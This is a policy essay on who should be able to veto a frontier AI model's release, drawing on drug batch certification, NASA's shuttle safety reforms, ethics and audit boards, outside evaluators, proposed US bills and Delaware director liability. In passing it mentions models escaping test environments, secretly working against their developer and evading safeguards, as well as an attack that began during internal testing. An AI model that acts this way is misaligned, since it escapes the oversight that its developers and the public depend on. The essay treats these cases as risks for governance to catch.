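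*Batch Release without a QP* quotes the EU's manufacturing guidelines, under which the Qualified Person has to ensure that each batch meets the applicable requirements. This gives the person something definite to check, such as the strength of a tablet or the result of a contamination test. But it only helps if the requirements cover the right dangers. In 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, that Qualified Persons had certified, probably in good faith. The batches contained a probable carcinogen. A Chinese supplier had changed its chemical process years earlier, and the standard tests did not cover the resulting impurity.

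An AI committee has a worse version of this problem. Its members can confirm that a model passed every required test and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in the boosters, and the engineers did not want to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend launching. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

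The engineers had no vote, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that the engineers had objected. The managers had also reversed the burden of proof by expecting the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. NASA would normally have expected the contractor to show that it was safe. Requiring a committee's approval for a release puts the burden back on the people who want the release.

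NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts in February 2003. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. Warwick reported that the accident investigation board found a "broken safety culture" that recalled Challenger. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, thought the shuttle programme should not decide its own safety margins.

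The board recommended an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would be the only body that could waive a technical standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define an anomaly mattered because shuttle managers had got used to damaged seals and falling foam after earlier flights survived them. AI companies could similarly get used to models escaping from test environments if they treated each escape as a routine bug.

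The authority's money was to come directly from NASA headquarters, for a good historical reason. In the early 1960s, the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's reliability and quality office, even though it was the main programme the office was supposed to check. The board's report, CAIB, noted that by 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts.

### NASA's technical authority today

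NASA (2004) described a new Engineering and Safety Center, which provides independent tests and analysis. It advises projects but does not run them. NASA also set up a technical authority, which it later divided among engineering, safety and health specialists. Each group has its own chain of command up to headquarters, and the projects it checks do not control its funding. Project managers need the relevant specialists' agreement to waive a requirement or accept a risk to people's safety.

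If they disagree, either side can file a formal dissent. The people involved write down the facts and their positions, and the dispute goes up one level at a time until someone resolves it, if necessary as far as the Administrator, who runs NASA and has the last word. This would have helped the Thiokol engineers' warning reach NASA's leadership in 1986, although nobody can know whether NASA would have cancelled the launch.

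In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that more foam would come off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, had the final say and overruled them. The two officials accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and came back safely.

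A safe landing doesn't prove Griffin was right, since a launch with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster will usually go well. But unlike the managers in 1986, he knew about the objections, and everyone could see who had taken responsibility. A veto would have delayed the launch until after a redesign, which might have taken months.

In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. Several thrusters failed on the way, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home safely. After weeks of tests and debate, NASA polled its managers and technical authorities, who supported bringing Starliner back empty. The capsule landed without serious trouble in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

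This time the more cautious side won, even though Boeing, a powerful contractor, disagreed and its reputation suffered considerably. But NASA could use SpaceX to fetch the crew. If Starliner had been the only way home, the decision would have been much harder. The August decision was a good one, but it did not excuse the earlier decisions that had put the crew in that position. In February 2026 NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, and its new Administrator criticised the leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware.

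### What carries over to AI releases

Without an agreed standard for a safe model, an AI safety committee would be more like an ethics board than a Qualified Person, and it could expect an ethics board's problems, including inconsistent decisions and arguments about what counts as reasonable. The lack of a standard also makes personal liability harder to justify. It is fair to punish someone for certifying a batch that failed its purity test, but much less fair to punish them for a judgment on which competent experts disagreed.

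A company could reduce this problem by dividing the work. A named person could certify that staff ran every required test, that the committee received all the results, and that the model on the company's servers is the one staff tested. These facts can be certified now, and the signer could be personally liable for a false certificate. The committee would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and its members would not face the same liability for an honest mistake.

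The need for a veto also depends on whether the company can undo a release. A drug company can recall a batch, but not the tablets people have already taken. An ethics board can suspend a study after it has started. A shuttle could not return to the launch pad once its boosters were burning. Running a model on the company's own servers is closer to starting a study, because the company can shut off access, though some damage may already have happened. Publishing the weights is closer to launching a shuttle, because the company can't take them back. A company that wanted to limit its committee's veto could sensibly apply it first to releases it can't reverse.

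A large drug factory may need certificates every day, and a busy ethics board reviews many studies a month. The people making these decisions get a lot of practice, and one refusal rarely threatens the institution. An AI company has only a few major releases a year, and one of them may account for much of its expected revenue. Its committee would face pressure more like that before a shuttle launch. Institutions quietly accept most ethics board decisions, but that doesn't reliably predict what would happen if a committee refused a flagship model.

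Frequent decisions also help people notice mistakes. A Qualified Person who rejects too many good batches will soon hear about it from colleagues who have the test results. But if a safety committee blocks one model, people may never find out whether it would have caused harm.

Regulators enforce the vetoes held by American ethics boards and European Qualified Persons. A university that ignores its ethics board can lose federal research money, and a drug company that ignores its Qualified Person can lose its licence. NASA mostly polices itself, and its leaders can overrule its technical authorities. AI companies are closer to NASA's position, because neither California nor New York requires them to have a committee that can refuse a release.

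But a regulator can also make a committee worse by checking the wrong things. Between 1998 and 2002, federal officials suspended or restricted research at eight major American hospitals and universities. According to IFP, inspectors then concentrated on small procedural faults, such as missing records of a review. Universities responded by hiring compliance staff, and their boards came to spend more effort on documentation, because a missing form could cost a university millions of dollars while a thoughtless approval might never be noticed.

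In its 2023 review, GAO suggested several other ways to judge ethics boards, including mock protocols, which are invented studies used to test whether a board notices their flaws. A regulator could test an AI safety committee the same way by sending it a report on an imaginary model, with a dangerous result hidden in an appendix, and seeing whether anyone asks about the result before the committee votes to approve the release.

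## Can a committee inside the company be independent?

Safety committee members might notice a dangerous result and approve the model anyway because they want to keep their seats or own shares in the company. Independence should protect against this, but the usual legal test covers only some conflicts of interest. Under New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules, a director generally fails the test if the company has employed them within the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in a year beyond director's fees. A director who passes may still owe their seat to the chief executive and learn about new models only from the chief executive's slides.

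### Six things to check

A committee's independence is easier to judge by looking separately at who appoints and removes its members, how long they serve, what pay and shares they receive, whether the committee has its own staff and lawyers, what information it can see, and whether it has the power to publish. A company could disclose most of these arrangements without revealing anything about its models.

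Whoever appoints the members can choose people who will agree with management. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate formation committee will often be the best way to choose the first members. After that, they prefer a body that chooses its own members, since otherwise the company could gradually change the body's direction through appointments. But a group that chooses its own successors can become insular.

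Once there is a dispute, the power to remove committee members matters more than the power to appoint them. The same paper recommends requiring a special majority and a special reason for removal, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and says that no member should be removed over the substance of a decision. Fixed terms also help, but if they are renewable, whoever decides on renewal has leverage over the members. A single six-year term would avoid that, but the committee couldn't keep good members for longer.

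Unpaid members can't give the work much time, but members paid by the company could lose that income if they displease it. The company can reduce this dependence by putting several years of their pay into a trust in advance. Shares create a separate conflict of interest, because members who hold them gain when a successful model goes on sale.

The committee also needs its own staff and lawyers. If it has to ask the company's general counsel whether it may block a launch, the answer comes from someone who works for the chief executive. (OpenAI's SSC has no oversight staff that outsiders know of, and several of its members also sit on the company's board.)

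Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold facts from the committee, delay them or bury them in long documents, possibly without meaning to. They add that reports from management may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative. They expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective, and advise combining several sources and cross-checking them.

The power to publish gives even an advisory committee some influence, because management then has to publicly defend overruling it. It also lets outsiders see whether the committee does anything, which they can't tell from Kolter's brief testimony about two requests for delay.

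A committee that does well on five of these points can still fail because of the sixth. For example, members with secure seats and their own lawyers could approve a dangerous model if nobody shows them the test it failed.

### When decisions should bind

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. They think most of the answers depend on the company, but they lean toward binding decisions. They expect a board with binding powers to reduce risk more effectively and to be a more credible commitment, though they also expect many companies to refuse for fear of losing power.

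If a company does accept binding decisions, the paper recommends specifying whether and when it can override them. One option would let directors overturn a decision only with at least the same percentage majority as the ethics board had. If an ethics board of 11 blocked a model by nine votes to two, for example, six of seven directors would have to vote to release it. This would make a nearly unanimous refusal very hard to reverse but let directors more easily overturn a decision that split the experts, so it isn't a veto in the strict sense.

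The paper's list of possible tasks for an ethics board suggests a division between advisory and binding decisions, although the paper does not say which decisions should bind. The board could advise on research priorities, partnerships and fundraising, which rarely involve a single yes-or-no question and require the directors to weigh many other things. It could also review particular releases, which are better suited to binding decisions because the question is narrow and the board can examine evidence about one model.

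Voting rules that look like formalities can decide whether a model is released. Schuett and colleagues note that a high quorum or a large required majority biases a board towards inaction. A deadlock blocks a release that needs the committee's approval, but allows one that goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it. A committee that can meet only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency.

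They also raise the possibility of one outside board working for several companies. It would see more cases and build more expertise. It might also apply the same standard to rivals, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of having the strictest committee. But a mistake by a shared board would affect every company that used it.

### Google, Axon and Meta

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Google planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial appointees. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down about a week after announcing it.

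The council failed at the appointment stage, before anyone could learn whether Google would listen to it. As at OpenAI in 2023, the pressure came from staff rather than management. An outside committee depends on employees for much of its information, so it needs members whom employees will at least talk to.

Axon's board and Meta's Oversight Board lasted long enough to compare on more of the six points. The facts in the table come from Schuett and colleagues and describe both boards as of early 2023.

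| | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| **First members** | Chosen by Axon's directors | Chosen by a formation committee that Meta set up |
| **Time** | Two official meetings a year, with contact in between | Part-time work, with three-year terms renewable twice |
| **Pay** | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| **Support** | Staff from the Policing Project, an outside group | $20 million a year, through a trust funded several years ahead |
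| **Power** | Advice | Binding decisions on individual posts, advice on policy |

A member of Axon's AI ethics board who attended both meetings earned $15,000 a year, too little to make most experts afraid of losing the job. The board had outside help with research and published two annual reports. Its weakness was that Axon could announce a product without consulting it, as the company did with the school drones in June 2022.

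The mass resignation had some effect. Axon put the drone project on hold as the resignations became public. But members can resign only once, and the company can then replace them with less critical people. Axon's next ethics body had a narrower task: giving feedback on a limited number of products from the standpoint of racial equity and ethics.

Meta's Oversight Board is the most independent of the three on paper. Meta appoints the trustees, but the trustees appoint the members and pay them from money that Meta can't easily withdraw after a ruling it dislikes. However, Meta only has to consider and answer the board's policy advice.

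That limit mattered in January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but could not reverse them. Meta's willingness to obey the board on single posts is also weak evidence that an AI company would accept a binding decision on a release, because restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while stopping a flagship AI model could cost a developer billions of dollars.

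### What happened with audit committees

Ethics boards are few and recent, so audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, provide much more evidence. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent and barred members from accepting consulting fees from the company. The committee appoints and oversees the outside auditor, receives complaints about accounting, and can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

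Congress was less strict about expertise. A company only has to disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, explain why.

The research supports expertise at least as much as independence. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2004), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements*, matched 88 companies that had corrected their annual accounts between 1991 and 1999 with 88 similar companies that had not. Companies were less likely to need a correction if their audit committee was independent, met often or included a financial expert.

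*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 pairs of companies in the same way and found no link between an audit committee's independence and the chance of a correction. The chance was lower when the committee included an independent director with financial expertise. The two studies' findings differ on independence by itself but match on expertise.

Making every committee member independent may also add little once a majority are. Klein (2002), in *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, examined 692 annual observations of large American companies for unusual accounting adjustments, which can be a sign that managers are flattering the results. Adjustments tended to be smaller when a majority of the audit committee was independent, but she found no clear further benefit from full independence, which Congress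 later required.

All three studies used data from before the act. After it, almost every listed company had an independent committee, so there were few companies without one to compare against. Companies with honest managers may also be more likely to recruit experts, in which case the experts would deserve less of the credit.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, got around part of this problem by using the new rules as an experiment, since some companies already complied and others had to add outside directors. They also estimated how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, using measures such as how many financial analysts followed it and how far off their forecasts were. After outsiders joined, performance improved at companies where information was easy to get and got worse where it was hard to get.

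The study measured business performance, not safety, so its findings don't transfer directly. But frontier AI developers are secretive and their work is technically difficult, so they are among the hardest companies for outsiders to understand. Adding outsiders who can't follow the evidence might make decisions worse, and a company that adopted only the independence rule from Sarbanes-Oxley would be adopting the part with the more doubtful record. Expertise isn't enough either, since an accounting professor and former business school dean chaired Enron's audit committee.

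### Independence and knowledge

Most people who can judge the quality of tests on frontier models are current or former employees of AI developers. Many own shares in the company, have friends there or may want a job there later. If a company excluded all of them from its committee, the members would mainly be academics, former officials and executives from other industries, who would have to trust what staff told them.

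Employees know the company better than outside members do, but they find it harder to oppose management. Full-time outside members would learn more than part-time ones, but good candidates usually have other jobs they don't want to give up.

A mixed committee seems the best compromise. Most members could have no ties to the company, and one or two could be people who have worked on frontier models and since sold their shares. The OpenAI Foundation's choice of Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, partly fits this pattern. Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, though, so the committee would still need its own technical staff. Members could also sit in on research meetings, an idea from the ethics board paper, where they might hear about problems before reading a summary that plays them down.

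### Outside evaluators with desks inside

Another response is to separate finding the facts from making the decision. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months but belong to another organisation. In September 2026 Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on November 16 give them less. The agreements' main terms, which thezvi set out in detail, are as follows.

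| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| **METR** | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Covers that run only; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
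| **Transluce** | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| **Goodfire** | Examine models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish a claim based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Five months earlier, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post in which METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

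The assessors' access to people is weaker. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also approve each member of the research team in many cases.

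OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. That is reasonable for a pilot, but an employee is unlikely to report something awkward if the company will know about the conversation beforehand, especially so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

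As thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments in the agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a safety committee badly needs to know.

Anthropic gave METR broader terms in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

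These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

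Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own its shares or take its funding, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explained. It has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the company compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks.

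The comparison with bank inspectors is useful, but it overstates METR's independence. Inspectors are in a bank by law, and the bank can't choose them or send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Embedded evaluators solve much of the knowledge problem, since they can spend months on evidence that a part-time director sees for an afternoon, but they can't stop a release. A committee that chose the evaluators itself, received their reports without redactions and waited for them before voting would have both the information and the authority. Neither company has announced such an arrangement.

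### Who gave them the decision?

A fully independent committee raises a different objection, which is that four or five unelected people could keep a technology from hundreds of millions of users. The protections that make them independent would also make them hard to correct. Better appointments and longer terms make this objection stronger.

One reply is that nobody elected the chief executive either, who already makes the decision. A veto is also limited, because the committee can refuse a release but can't order one. This is a good reply to anyone content with the present system, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks neither the chief executive nor the committee should have the last word on a risk to the public.

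A company can reduce the problem by requiring the committee to publish its reasons. Giving the power to a government that voters can replace would solve it more completely.

### Proposals for a public power to stop a model

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Private organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess developers' safety practices. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

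*Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a summary of the bill, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the licensed assessors are independent of the AI industry. That would be a useful check, because assessors who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

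The government would learn about many problems that it could not act on. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that the bill has four triggers for a reportable safety incident, and three of them don't require any harm. The emergency power applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asked Congress to add tools that would push companies to fix gaps in their safeguards earlier.

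Anthropic's draft bill sets a more exact threshold. The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Registered outside evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. The framework behind the bill applies only to companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget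 above $1 billion.

A judge protects a company from an official who is misinformed or wants to punish it. But a hearing takes time, and the government would have to bring evidence about a model that the company understands far better. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act without first persuading a judge, which would be faster but easier to abuse. Anthropic would also gain from some of its own terms, because the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

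A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the attack involved an unreleased model and began during an internal test.

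None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing there in November. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill and on November 19 published an outline, but not the text of a new bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Anthropic's proposal was still an early private draft in November.

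Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. They would still need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and many more to override a presidential veto. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that some sceptical Republicans might help, but that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

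### What an internal veto would still add

If Congress passed one of these bills, a committee's veto would matter mainly for dangers below the government's threshold. Suppose a company expected a model to help criminals attack hospitals, causing $300 million in damage and 20 deaths. Anthropic's bill would not let the government block the model, but a committee could veto its release until engineers added better safeguards.

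The committee could also act sooner, for example by asking for another test months before a launch, when the danger was still uncertain and far from "imminent". If the company needed the committee's approval, management would have to show that the model was safe enough, whereas the government would have to persuade a judge that it was dangerous.

Unlike a company's own committee, a government power applies to every covered developer, and the company can't dissolve it or replace the people who use it. But officials who oppose regulation may leave it unused, and in 2026 the Trump administration rejected calls for more oversight.

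An independent committee might not escape political pressure either. Nvidia's directors announced on November 17, 2026 that they did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Lau and colleagues reported that the directors reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed them to. The White House could similarly press a safety committee to approve a model, particularly if officials believed China was about to release a better one.

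The two powers would work better together. A law could require a company to notify the Department of Commerce within a day whenever its committee refused a release, and again if anyone tried to override the refusal. The department would then know which models to examine and could show a judge that the company's own reviewers had thought a model too dangerous to release. Some committees might refuse less often if each refusal brought in the government, so the law should treat a refusal as a reason to examine the model, not as proof of wrongdoing by the company.

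## When must directors pay for a safety failure under company law?

A director who approves a dangerous AI model after a careless review will probably never pay damages for it under Delaware company law. Shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in the company's name, to recover its losses from a resulting disaster. But to win damages from the directors, they usually have to prove bad faith or some other disloyalty, and even extreme carelessness isn't enough.

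### Why carelessness rarely costs a director anything

Under the business judgment rule, the judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed their decision would benefit the company. To overcome that presumption, the shareholder must show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross negligence in how the directors reached the decision.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. The ruling alarmed boards and insurers, and the next year Delaware's legislature passed section 102(b)(7), which lets shareholders put an exculpation clause in the company's charter (*Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole*, 2023). Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* calls such clauses "ubiquitous".

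Under an exculpation clause, shareholders cannot win damages from directors by proving only carelessness. The clause bars only damages, so a court could still order the company to stop, according to National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023). Such an order is little use to shareholders who first hear of a model on the day of its release.

Officers, such as the chief executive, have weaker protection than directors. Since August 2022 a charter can exculpate some senior officers, but only in suits that shareholders bring over their own losses, not in derivative suits. If a model caused a disaster, the fines and lost business would mostly hurt the company, so the suit would be derivative and the clause would not protect officers. A chief executive who also sits on the board could therefore owe damages for carelessly managing a release, even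 if the clause covers their careless vote on it as a director.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporate code protects directors who rely in good faith on staff reports or on information from board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence. The rest of a board can therefore usually accept its safety committee's approval without repeating the review. But section 141(e) doesn't protect a committee member who read a report that the safeguards fail and approved the model anyway, because that member did not rely on the report.

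Under section 145, the company can pay a director's legal fees during the case if she promises to repay them should she turn out not to be entitled to the money. The company must cover the defence costs of a director or officer who wins. In a derivative suit, however, it generally can't pay a settlement or judgment for her, because it would be returning the money she had paid it.

Directors' and officers' insurance can pay instead of the directors. These policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only after a court has made a final finding of either, which a settlement avoids. Shareholders' lawyers also have a reason to settle. If they proved deliberate fraud or crime at trial, the insurer might refuse to pay, and few directors could pay hundreds of millions of dollars themselves.

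| Cost to a director | Can the company pay? | Can insurance pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence costs | Usually, as they arise | Yes, if the company can't or won't |
| Settlement of a derivative suit | Generally no | Usually |
| Derivative judgment for bad faith | Generally no | Depends on the policy's exclusions |
| Judgment in a suit by outsiders | Yes, if the director acted in good faith | Usually, within the policy's limits |

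### The duty to watch for danger

Exculpation doesn't cover bad faith, so shareholders who sue over a disaster usually rely on the oversight duty. This duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this.

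The judge, William Allen, thought the claims were weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he also wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information. They would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* quotes that phrase in discussing how boards should supervise AI. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

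Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against its directors because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed.

The court also set the test that judges still use. According to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), directors may be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith. The court treated such a failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause doesn't block the claim.

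For years after *Stone*, most of these suits failed early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed what a successful complaint could look like. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it had on sale. According to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), the recall nearly bankrupted Blue Bell.

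Blue Bell's managers had received reports of positive listeria tests. But the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report to it on food safety, and its minutes showed no discussion of the problem. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. It rejected the company's argument that following food regulations was enough, because rules for cleaning a factory don't ensure that the directors hear about contamination.

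The court treated food safety as "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. A court could easily treat dangerous capabilities the same way at a company that sells access to one family of AI models. If so, a good safety team and a published framework would not satisfy the duty unless the directors also received regular reports. But Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed that the facts at Blue Bell were unusual. Boards of large AI companies already discuss safety, so few plaintiffs will find minutes with no record of it.

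### Boeing before and after its reforms

Two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let most of the case go ahead because the complaint supported both kinds of oversight claim. As The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) summarised the ruling, the board had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings about the plane between the two crashes.

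Zurn ruled only on the shareholders' allegations, before any trial. She also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, so at that stage the directors faced a greater risk of liability than the executives who ran the company.

Two months later the parties settled for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to adopt new safety and oversight measures. Insurers paid the full amount, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The money went to Boeing, and the victims' families had to bring their own claims. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) puts the company's losses from the crashes at more than $20 billion, so one of the largest settlements of its kind recovered just over 1% of them.

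In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 Max over Portland, Oregon, injuring several people. Workers had removed the plug's bolts for a repair without recording it, and hadn't put them back. Shareholders sued again, citing dozens of supposed warnings in reports to the board. On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed the case.

By then Boeing's directors received many more reports on safety. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* describes a complaint with 95 pages on routine reports and presentations over three years. Zurn thought these showed directors doing their job. Some of the warnings had nothing to do with the door plug, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality. She wrote that directors who ignore a warning act in bad faith only if it makes the need to act so clear that ignoring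 it "implies a conscious disregard of duty".

The two cases are useful to compare because they involved the same company and the same judge. The reforms clearly helped Boeing's directors in court, but it's less clear how much they helped passengers, since a plane still left the factory without its bolts. Directors' liability depends on whether they made an honest effort to watch for danger. An AI company's committee could likewise receive excellent reports, discuss them every month, avoid any liability and still fail to prevent an accident.

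### McDonald's and the duties of officers

Delaware's courts had not clearly held that officers have an oversight duty of their own until January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery did so in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, for ignoring sexual harassment at the company and allegedly taking part in it. Laster reasoned that directors depend on the executives who run the company day to day for timely information.

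An officer's duty is mostly limited to their own area. A head of safety who sees evidence that a model's safeguards don't work should fix the problem or tell someone senior who can, while a head of marketing would normally have no such duty. A shareholder who sues still has to show bad faith, so honestly misreading a test result isn't a breach of this duty.

On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the oversight claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings with steps including hiring consultants and changing company policies. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explained that Laster dismissed the rest of the case on procedural grounds. The board was capable of deciding whether the company should sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders couldn't decide in its place. The January ruling still matters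 for AI companies because executives know far more about a model than directors do.

### Technology companies

Meta's directors were the first to face a trial on an oversight claim. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, had accepted a federal order to protect users' privacy. A political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, later obtained data on millions of users through another firm's app, and in 2019 the company paid the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion. Shareholders claimed that the directors had knowingly tolerated violations of the order and had overpaid the commission so that it would not pursue Mark Zuckerberg personally. The directors denied both claims, according to The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025).

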